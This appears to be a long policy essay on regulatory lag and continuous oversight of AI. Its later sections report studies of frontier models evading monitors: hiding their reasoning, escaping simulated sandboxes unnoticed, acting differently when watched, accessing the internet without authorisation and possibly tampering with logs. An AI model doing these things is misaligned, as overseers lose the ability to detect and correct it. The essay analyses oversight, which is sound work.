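Faster law may not always be the right answer to the pacing problem. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes this passage and retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed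 and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is hard.

Collingridge advised making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. By this standard, releasing a model on a company's own servers is safer than publishing its weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

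Croy objects that flexibility costs money, so a developer who cannot predict any of the harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. Croy takes the more moderate view that prediction is usually possible to some degree, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. That seems to describe AI in 2026 well. Nobody can list every harm the next model might do, but tests like AISI's can measure some of its dangerous abilities before release.

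The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society open to serious harm. Some rules, for instance, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and this computation is not included in the training threshold. The report also notes that developers hold much of the relevant evidence and often do not disclose it. A regulator without that evidence responds late even if its own procedures are quick.

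### The AI Act, date by date

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and some of its rules will not apply until 2028. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the latest dates, which the EU changed in July 2026.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the final text | 38 |
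| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts amendments | 63 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies generally, and the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 |
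| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | 87 |

The AI Act took about three years to adopt, or about seven counting the wait until its rules for high-risk systems apply. That wait (42 or 50 months) is longer than the debate before adoption. Companies need some of that time to prepare, and standards bodies need it to write the technical standards that companies will follow. A quicker vote in Parliament would have shortened only the time to adoption.

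The 2026 amendments show that EU lawmakers can move faster, although in this case they delayed a remedy. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amendments postponed them by 16 months. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the EU needed less than eight months to make the change, compared with more than three years to agree the original rules. It published the amendments nine days before the rules were due to apply. A narrow change with a fixed deadline is much easier to agree than a new law.

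Counting from the proposal also leaves out the time it takes lawmakers to notice a problem. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems designed for specific purposes. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users two months later. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, and the EU adopted them about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. That was quick for a law because a suitable bill was already under discussion. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 44 months after the release.

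### Two faster responses

CISA's patching directive took far less time. On 2 June 2026 the US president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian government systems. CISA issued its directive eight days later.

CISA probably did not write the whole directive in those eight days. It built on its two earlier directives and used a legal power it already had. The deadlines do not bind agencies until 7 December, 188 days after the order, because agencies first have to change their procedures.

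The cloud-approval programme FedRAMP was just as quick, announcing six days after the directive that it would bring forward its own mandatory rules on software flaws from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It could do this because it had already put the rules out for comment in August 2025 and tried them with cloud companies from February to May 2026. Providers that miss the new date can keep their approval until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan.

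Regulators took longer to ground Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and the stakes were much higher. The first fatal crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

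| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive, decision | Executive order | Directive issued | 8 |
| CISA directive, in force | Executive order | Deadlines apply | 188 |
| 737 MAX, from first crash | 29 October 2018 | US grounding | 135 |
| 737 MAX, from second crash | 10 March 2019 | US grounding | 3 |
| AI Act, decision | Proposal | Adoption | 1,149 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal | Enforcement powers | 1,929 |

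The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX on the day of the first crash, but it had not agreed on how much evidence would justify doing so. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, later published by a congressional committee, estimated that the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The FAA judged that the new instructions would contain the risk until Boeing had changed the software. If the agency had agreed beforehand on a level of estimated risk that would require grounding, the December analysis might have led to one before the second crash.

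Grounding an aircraft works even before anyone fully understands the fault. Permanently fixing the 737 MAX took much longer, and the FAA did not let it fly passengers again until November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Disconnecting a vulnerable server or restoring an earlier AI model has the same advantage, but a regulator loses that advantage if it must wait for a complete explanation before acting.

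CISA and the FAA both had existing powers, a clear event to respond to and a remedy they had used before. Lawmakers working on the AI Act started with none of these. The American cases are also narrower. A CISA official told AFCEA, a defence communications and technology association, that the agency's authority extends only to the civilian executive branch, so private companies, hospitals and local governments can choose whether to follow its directive. For AI developers, the executive order provides only a voluntary framework and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Keeping the framework voluntary was a political choice as well as a legal limit, and a quicker procedure would not change it.

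### How much a capability can grow during a delay

A delay matters more if the technology changes in the meantime. If a capability doubles every T months, a delay of L months multiplies it by:

**growth = 2^(L/T)**

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. With this value for T, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(2.96/3.6), or about 1.8, during a delay of 90 days (2.96 months). The last column of the table assumes that progress slows to one doubling every seven months.

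| Delay | Growth if T = 3.6 months | Growth if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 1.05 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |

The two columns show similar growth for short delays but differ by a factor of nine at two years. The claim that capabilities will grow a hundredfold while a law is under discussion depends on a very fast trend continuing for two more years. On the same assumption, capabilities would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month postponement in the AI Act.

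METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The 27 hours is how long the work would take a person, not how long the model runs, and nobody can rely on the model for a job of that length because it fails half the time.

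Risk does not rise in proportion to the time horizon, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well others defend themselves. At METR's rate, time horizons roughly triple in six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data rose by only 10% from one half-year to the next. Risk can also rise more suddenly than the time horizon, as when OpenAI's models went from always failing on AISI's hardened network to almost always succeeding. A model that can do most steps of an attack may be of little use to an attacker who needs to complete all of them, until a slightly better model can do them all.

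The formula is most useful for judging which rules will become outdated. A law that specifies a capability level or an amount of computing power may be obsolete by the time it applies, but a duty to report serious incidents can stay the same while models improve, provided lawmakers have defined an incident well.

### Can anyone measure governance lag?

Most writing on the pacing problem asserts that law is slow without measuring how slow. Liu proposes a way to measure it for embodied AI, which means robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement. Liu is mainly concerned with the effects on workers and divides the delay into three lags:

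- Observational lag is the time until reliable information shows where companies are using the machines and how work has changed.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified warning sign to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu counts an action as a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Under this rule, the EU's institutional lag in the Hugging Face incident would arguably still have been running on 6 December 2026, because the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

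The rule is less clear for new laws. The EU adopted the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses in June 2024, but companies will not have to meet them until December 2027, three and a half years later. An analyst could measure to either date, but response latency ends when the remedy takes effect, so it runs to the later one.

Liu also wants to know what share of deployments the reports cover. Suppose ten companies introduce robots that cause problems, two of them report it, and a regulator responds to each report in 30 days. The average response time is 30 days, even though eight of the ten cases got no response. Verizon's median patching time has the same weakness.

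Little of the necessary data exists. Robot statistics show that factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but not which of these use general AI models, which tasks they took over or what happened to the workers. Liu would require large users, installers and platform operators in the most exposed industries to report regularly. Each report would identify:

- the system, its model version and its location;
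- the companies that supplied and installed it;
- the tasks affected and the hours the system ran;
- major changes to how people work, with totals for the workforce.

These reports could then trigger action automatically. In Liu's example, a warehouse gets a review if its robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. A warehouse would cross both thresholds if robot hours rose from 10,000 to 12,500 (25%) and worker hours fell from 50,000 to 44,000 (12%). A review would also follow if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market.

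Liu says the thresholds are only illustrations and have no empirical support yet. Companies could also manipulate the figures, for instance by moving workers' hours into a different task category. Liu therefore recommends records that outsiders can audit and thresholds that regulators revise over time. Governments would also first need the legal power to demand the reports, and passing that legislation could take years. Until then, Liu suggests using cruder signs such as announcements of large deployments, redundancy notices and regional wage trends.

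### The case for slow lawmaking

Some of the delay in lawmaking serves a purpose. If the EU had adopted its 2021 proposal for the AI Act within a year, the new law would have had no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that prescriptive rules for a new technology risk freezing early assumptions into law. The EU avoided one such mistake partly because it was slow and partly because it was lucky, since a major change in AI just after the vote would have left the new law outdated.

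Slow procedures give people time to find mistakes. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow argues that democratic debate often reveals risks that a rushed decision would miss, and credits the AI Act's provisions on bias and accountability to its long negotiation. Enow contrasts this with China's Covid-tracking apps, which confined people to lockdown through errors they had no effective way to challenge. These are examples rather than a systematic comparison, and they do not show how much time is enough, since legislators may find most mistakes in the first year of debate and spend the next two bargaining.

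Appeals are especially valuable when dangerous products are rare. Suppose a regulator checks 100 products a year, one of which is dangerous, and its test catches that one but also flags 5% of the others. It would suspend about six products, five of them wrongly. If suspensions were permanent and nobody could contest them, most of the harm from the regulator's decisions would fall on companies whose products were safe.

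Consultation also makes it harder for one interest to control the rules. US agencies can sometimes adopt a rule without the usual public comments, but they have to withdraw it if anyone objects. Marchant and colleagues' book describes this procedure as suitable for minor changes but problematic for important ones. An agency that skipped consultation on important rules would act faster, but it might hear only from the companies with the best access to its staff. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the industry it regulates, because companies have more reason than the public to influence it.

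### Standing powers and triggers agreed in advance

Lawmakers can keep most of these benefits and still respond quickly if they hold the debate before the failure. Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to consult, hear evidence and agree on a rule, and a regulator then needs one month to apply it. The response takes 25 months if the legislature starts after the failure, but only one month if it has already agreed what the regulator may do and when. The public has just as much say either way. FedRAMP's six-day change of plan worked roughly this way, because cloud companies had already commented on the rules and tried them.

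In the EU, a delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without a full legislative process. Verfassungsblog acknowledges that this gives up some democratic legitimacy, but points out that a delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the governments in the Council object, and that either can revoke the Commission's power. In 2023 the Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The final Act lets it add uses only within the areas already listed, so addressing a dangerous use in an unlisted area would require a new law.

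Older debates about outdated statutes involve the same choice. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose work Marchant and colleagues' book discusses, opposed letting agencies update them because he thought agencies would take too narrow a view, were open to capture by industry and did not represent the majority well enough. He preferred to let judges do it, but in many countries that would conflict with the role of the courts, and courts are rarely quick. Enow would let standing expert bodies make technical decisions within limits that elected representatives set, subject to audit and review.

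Triggers agreed in advance work only for kinds of failure that somebody has foreseen, a weakness Collingridge would have recognised. CISA can set a three-day deadline for a listed flaw because it has seen many such flaws. Lawmakers writing triggers for AI in 2021 would probably not have thought of agents that break into another company's systems to find the answers to a test.

A regulator needs a broader emergency power for failures that nobody foresaw, and the lack of prior debate is most worrying when it uses that power. One safeguard is to make emergency orders temporary. A regulator could suspend a system at once, hear the company's appeal within weeks, and let the order lapse after 90 days unless it had evidence to renew it. But legislatures often renew temporary laws without looking carefully at whether they worked, according to Marchant and colleagues' book. Requiring the regulator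 to publish its evidence before each renewal would make careless renewal harder.

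## Can oversight become continuous?

A regulator cannot use an emergency power until it learns that something has failed. Many supervisors depend on point-in-time assessments, which certify a system as it stood on one date. Under continuous oversight, evidence arrives constantly and can trigger action without waiting for a scheduled review. Live evidence alone saves less time than one might expect, because much of the delay comes after somebody has noticed the problem. It saves far more when people have already agreed who will act and what they will do first. Continuous oversight is harder for frontier AI because the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

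### What live detection saves

If a review takes place every R days and a failure is equally likely to begin on any day, the next review comes R/2 days later on average. A review every 30 days therefore finds a failure after 15 days. Suppose that the organisation then needs 20 days to decide what to do and 10 to do it:

**15 + 20 + 10 = 45 days**

Perfect live detection would remove the 15-day wait for detection, cutting the total delay from 45 days to 30. A weekly review would cut it to 33.5 days, achieving most of that saving without live monitoring.

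| Arrangement | Detecting | Deciding | Acting | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 30 days | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Review every 7 days | 3.5 | 20 | 10 | 33.5 |
| Live detection | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Review every 30 days, with an agreed first step | 15 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Live detection, with an agreed first step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An organisation that reviews monthly but has settled its first step in advance responds faster (17 days) than one with perfect detection and no plan (30 days). To decide and act within a day each, an organisation needs an agreed threshold, so that nobody has to debate whether the evidence is bad enough, and a person on duty with the authority to act on it. The first step should also be reversible, such as pausing a system or restoring an earlier version. People can accept acting on weak evidence if a mistake would interrupt service for only a few hours.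 The two days in the last row are the time needed to end the danger, but a permanent repair may still take the full 30.

OpenAI has published a case with similar proportions (linked in Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). One of the company's agents reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Detection took at most 15 of about 168 minutes, or 9%. Instant detection would therefore have saved at most 15 minutes, while OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts would have saved about two hours if it had applied.

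The R/2 formula also assumes that the review notices the failure. If each review has only a chance p of doing so, the average wait is longer:

**average wait = R × (1/p − 1/2)**

If each monthly review has a 50% chance of catching a failure (p = 0.5), the average time to detection is 45 days, compared with 15 if every review catches it. Missed failures are a worse problem for live monitoring. If a monitor cannot recognise some kind of failure, running it every second doesn't help, and the failure stays hidden until somebody checks for it in a different way.

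### The argument of *Certifying Ghosts*

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) makes the most forceful case against point-in-time assessment, arguing that AI agents undermine the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. From 11 December 2027, most of the Act's requirements will apply to digital products sold in the EU. One is that a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the manufacturer places it on the market. The manufacturer has the product assessed once, and again only after a "substantial modification".

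The Act requires manufacturers to run a process for finding and fixing flaws, but it does not require flawless products. Mayoral-Vilches identifies four unstated premises that this process depends on. In the table, a rule "bends" if regulators can save it by reinterpreting the existing text, and "breaks" if running the process better would not help.

| Premise | Rule that depends on it | Verdict in *Certifying Ghosts* |
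|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | Handle flaws according to risk | Bends |
| The flaws known at sale are a good guide to the product's security afterwards | No known exploitable flaws at sale, one assessment | Breaks |
| Exploitation is rare and distinct enough to notice | Report actively exploited flaws | Breaks |
| Fixes keep pace with discovery | Remediate without delay | Breaks |

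The verdict on scarce skill seems right. Agents will overwhelm manufacturers with reports, but the Act lets manufacturers fix the dangerous flaws first and document their reasons. An appendix to the paper finds that neither severity ratings nor EPSS, a score that estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, identified the flaws that attackers used soonest. If manufacturers could not tell which flaws to fix first, this rule would fail too. But the data include only exploited flaws, so they cannot show whether EPSS serves its main purpose, which is to separate those flaws from the great majority that attackers never use.

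The argument about security after sale is the strongest of the four. A camera can pass its assessment, and a week later somebody can use an AI agent, at about $100 per attempt, to find a flaw it already had. Since the manufacturer hasn't modified the camera, nothing triggers a new assessment. The certificate is still accurate about the day of sale, but a buyer would be wrong to assume it describes the camera's security today.

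The Act continues to apply after the sale, however. During a support period, normally at least five years, the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date, test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and distribute the updates. Under Article 57, authorities can also require measures against a product that complies with every rule if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety, among other interests. Mayoral-Vilches writes that the Act has no mechanism to account for attackers' growing capability. That is true of the certificate but too strong a claim about the Act as a whole. The gap is that no outsider has to check the product again on any schedule, so oversight after the sale depends mostly on the manufacturer's diligence.

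The claim that exploitation will stop being a distinct event is still a prediction. Mayoral-Vilches argues that if automated attacks become constant, there will be "reliable evidence" of exploitation for every product or for none, and the reporting duty will lose its meaning. For now, attackers use so few published flaws that a manufacturer can treat an exploited one as exceptional. Disputes are likely over borderline cases, such as the failed attempts against PHP before its patch came out.

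For the last premise, the paper relies on the Zero Day Clock, whose recent median times to exploitation are too low because the follow-up is short. The paper repeats the analysis with the EU's own vulnerability database, where the median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 5 days for those published in 2023. It acknowledges that this adds little, because 1,628 of the 1,632 records also appear in CISA's list. In VulnCheck's data, most newly exploited flaws were first attacked more than a month after publication, so fixing flaws promptly is still worthwhile, although it cannot prevent attacks that come before the fix. A fix also helps only if customers install it, so the Act requires automatic security updates, switched on by default, where they suit the product.

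Mayoral-Vilches wants to replace the one-off certificate with "continuous and agent-operated" conformity, in which an AI agent keeps probing the product and feeds its findings into repairs. In tests on two robots, a defensive agent cut the share of objectives that an attacking agent achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. These results come from a product that Mayoral-Vilches's company sells, and the paper describes its reported response times of under 8 and 12 seconds as illustrative. Mayoral-Vilches also concedes that a defensive agent gives attackers a new target and would need human supervision, and that the cost would burden small manufacturers.

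Under a less demanding proposal in the same paper, regulators could reopen an assessment when the threat changes materially, not only when the product does. This agreed threshold would provide much of the benefit without requiring every product, including lawn mowers, to run a defensive AI. The paper predicts that an EU body will propose a mechanism of this kind by the end of 2028.

### Three schemes already in use

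The US government's rules for cloud services come closest to what *Certifying Ghosts* calls for. Until now, most approved providers have scanned for flaws monthly, which FedRAMP says is not enough to meet CISA's new deadlines. A provider that relied only on scans every 30 days would discover only about one in ten affected systems within three days. The rules that become mandatory on 7 December 2026 require ongoing detection and response instead.

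Two features of FedRAMP's rules shorten the deciding stage. Providers must assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw unless evidence shows otherwise, so missing information leads to a faster response. A provider can also get more time for the full repair by blocking access to the flaw so that attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or automate its use. People still judge whether a flaw is exploitable and whether there are "valid technical reasons" to leave a known exploited one open. FedRAMP's own enforcement is not continuous. It can revoke a provider's certification only after a three-month grace period, and agencies that depend on the service would not welcome revocation.

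The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a different delay, the wait for permission to change a product. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain the AI in a medical device might need a new FDA review each time, and the agency's target for a common type of review is 90 days, excluding the time the company spends answering questions. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely benefits and risks, and the tests each change must pass. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on data from new hospitals as long as the software still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

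Such a plan allows continuous updates without continuous supervision. The FDA may see less of the product between reviews than it did before, and it relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly. Any change outside the plan, such as using the stroke software on children, still needs a new review. The plan is best suited to planned improvements, and it can speed up a repair only if somebody foresaw that kind of repair.

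Nuclear regulators use people instead of data feeds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended its resident inspector programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and has usually kept at least two inspectors at each operating site. They have offices there, can enter almost any part of the plant unannounced, and move on after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Their presence is close to continuous, though two people cannot watch a plant around the clock. They still send serious findings to the regulator's offices, where staff assess them.

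The fastest response in the nuclear system comes from the operating licence rather than the inspectors. If one of the emergency diesel generators fails, a typical licence gives the operator a fixed time, often 72 hours, to restore it. After that, the operator must shut the reactor down within a few hours. The regulator and the operator agreed this limit in the licence, so they don't have to argue about it during the emergency.

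The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows that having inspectors on site is not always enough to catch a serious problem early. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years. The regulator had wanted plants of this type to check for related cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February, partly because of what the company had told it. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the regulator.

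### Reviews that arrive three months late

Outside oversight of frontier AI still consists mostly of periodic reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. METR reviewed two parts of it, and the reviews came out on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after 15 July. At METR's estimated rate of progress, models' time horizons double in about the longer of those two periods.

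The October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring system was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

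METR agreed because the model's capabilities were limited, and this makes the delay more serious. Limited capabilities do not carry over to a stronger model the way good safeguards might, so the conclusion needs checking again whenever a stronger model arrives.

The November review covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is much less useful when outsiders confirm it 113 days later, and only as plausible.

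Waiting can improve a review, though. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's February report, which had rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR found that the report relied heavily on a small staff survey, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. It agreed because three months of further evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. That evidence did not exist in February, so a live feed could not have supplied it. Continuous oversight is better at catching sudden failures than at settling questions about a model's capabilities that take time to answer.

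### Monitoring models while they run

AI developers have live evidence about their own models. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), they usually get it by having one frontier AI agent read another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person, but warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

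A monitor's timing matters as much as its inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the model has acted, from blocking measures. The latter include sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach) and classifiers that stop an action before it happens. Asynchronous monitoring shortens the time to detection, which is enough when harm builds up over days and people can undo it. Only blocking helps against an irreversible act that takes seconds.

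AISI's December figures, summarised in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), show why developers cannot take either kind of monitoring for granted. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning text has nothing to read when a model works this way. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it in normal use.

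In another test, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so as a rough share of all runs:

**(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%**

AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result therefore doesn't show how often the model would escape from a real company's systems, but it is still a warning about monitors that look only at actions. The newest model AISI tested, from an unnamed developer, reached 32%, which is lower than Mythos 5.2 but more than double the earlier figures. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence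 & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Models may also suspect that a pre-release review is a test. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, periodic tests will overrate its behaviour, and evidence from real use becomes more valuable. That evidence is also imperfect, because AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

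Anthropic is trying to rely less on written reasoning to monitor its models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team therefore works on white-box monitoring, which inspects the activity inside the model. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

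AISI itself had to add real-time monitoring after agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which it reported in August. It paused its highest-risk tests, and according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it introduced the monitoring, tightened internet access and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them around the end of September. AISI could pause at once because it ran the tests and needed nobody's permission, but for several weeks it could not measure some of the abilities it most wants to track.

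### False alarms

A monitor that flags too much soon stops being useful, and a large search can produce millions of flags. In 2026, after a January incident came to light only in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of unauthorised internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a simple first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

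At one minute per transcript, the second stage would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or some 85 years of full-time work, so automation was the only practical choice. The volume of flagged runs also means that a live system cannot simply pause whatever looks suspicious. A monitor as broad as the first scan would have paused one run in 52. Almost all the paused runs would have been harmless, and staff would have learned to ignore the monitor or switched it off.

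A sensible design therefore starts with a filter that uses little compute, follows it with a more careful automatic review, and leaves the few remaining cases to people. How readily it should pause a system depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

Anthropic took so long to find the January incident because its first search, in July, left out the January transcripts, not because of false alarms. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Better detection software would not have helped, because it would not have had the right records.

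### Overseers with the same blind spots

Adding a second automated overseer helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each misses 10% of failures independently, both miss only 1%. But suppose that whenever one misses a failure, the other has a 50% chance of missing it as well:

**0.10 × 0.50 = 5%**

The second overseer then catches half of the misses instead of nine tenths. Such overlap is likely when the overseer and the system it watches come from the same family of models. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's own work, and Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. A weakness common to Claude models could therefore affect both the behaviour and the check on it, though neither fact shows that the reviews were wrong.

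Rein also raises the possibility that a monitored agent tampers with the evidence. Today's agents are poor at hiding misbehaviour and have left plenty of traces in logs and reasoning text. Rein argues that developers should nevertheless treat everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display it as they would any critical security system. Otherwise, even better monitoring software could be reading a false record.

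A developer can make failures less likely to coincide by using another company's model as the overseer, or by combining monitors that read text with ones that inspect internal activity. People can also check a random sample of the runs that every monitor passed. If 0.3% of those runs contain a missed failure, a sample of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one:

**1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 95%**

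Random checks can reveal a common blind spot in a monitor, but they will almost never find the rare event that causes a disaster. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, the chance of catching it this way is only 0.1%.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside reviewers see only what the developer shows them. For its October review, METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered, but readers still had to take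 much of the argument on trust.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed more continuous oversight. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up, he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators will track, among other things, how well people oversee the AI agents working on Anthropic's systems. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei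 included evaluators inside laboratories among his principles for a law.

This would shorten detection considerably. Someone who works in the building might hear of a worrying result within days instead of three months, and could ask for records that a company would not think to include in a report. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed that the July search left out the January transcripts.

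The obvious objection is that the company chooses its own supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An auditor with such ties would often have to step aside. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while leading the race it wants to slow.

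Amodei models the proposal on banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. The comparison supports Gyges's point about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. It also shows that access and legal power together may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had detected many of the weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time.

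A law could make evaluators' access to AI laboratories irrevocable, require evaluators to report serious findings to a regulator as well as to the laboratory, and specify which findings oblige the laboratory to pause. Hiring enough qualified people would be harder, because the laboratories compete for the same experts and can pay them more.

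## Should the release of capable models wait for institutions to catch up?

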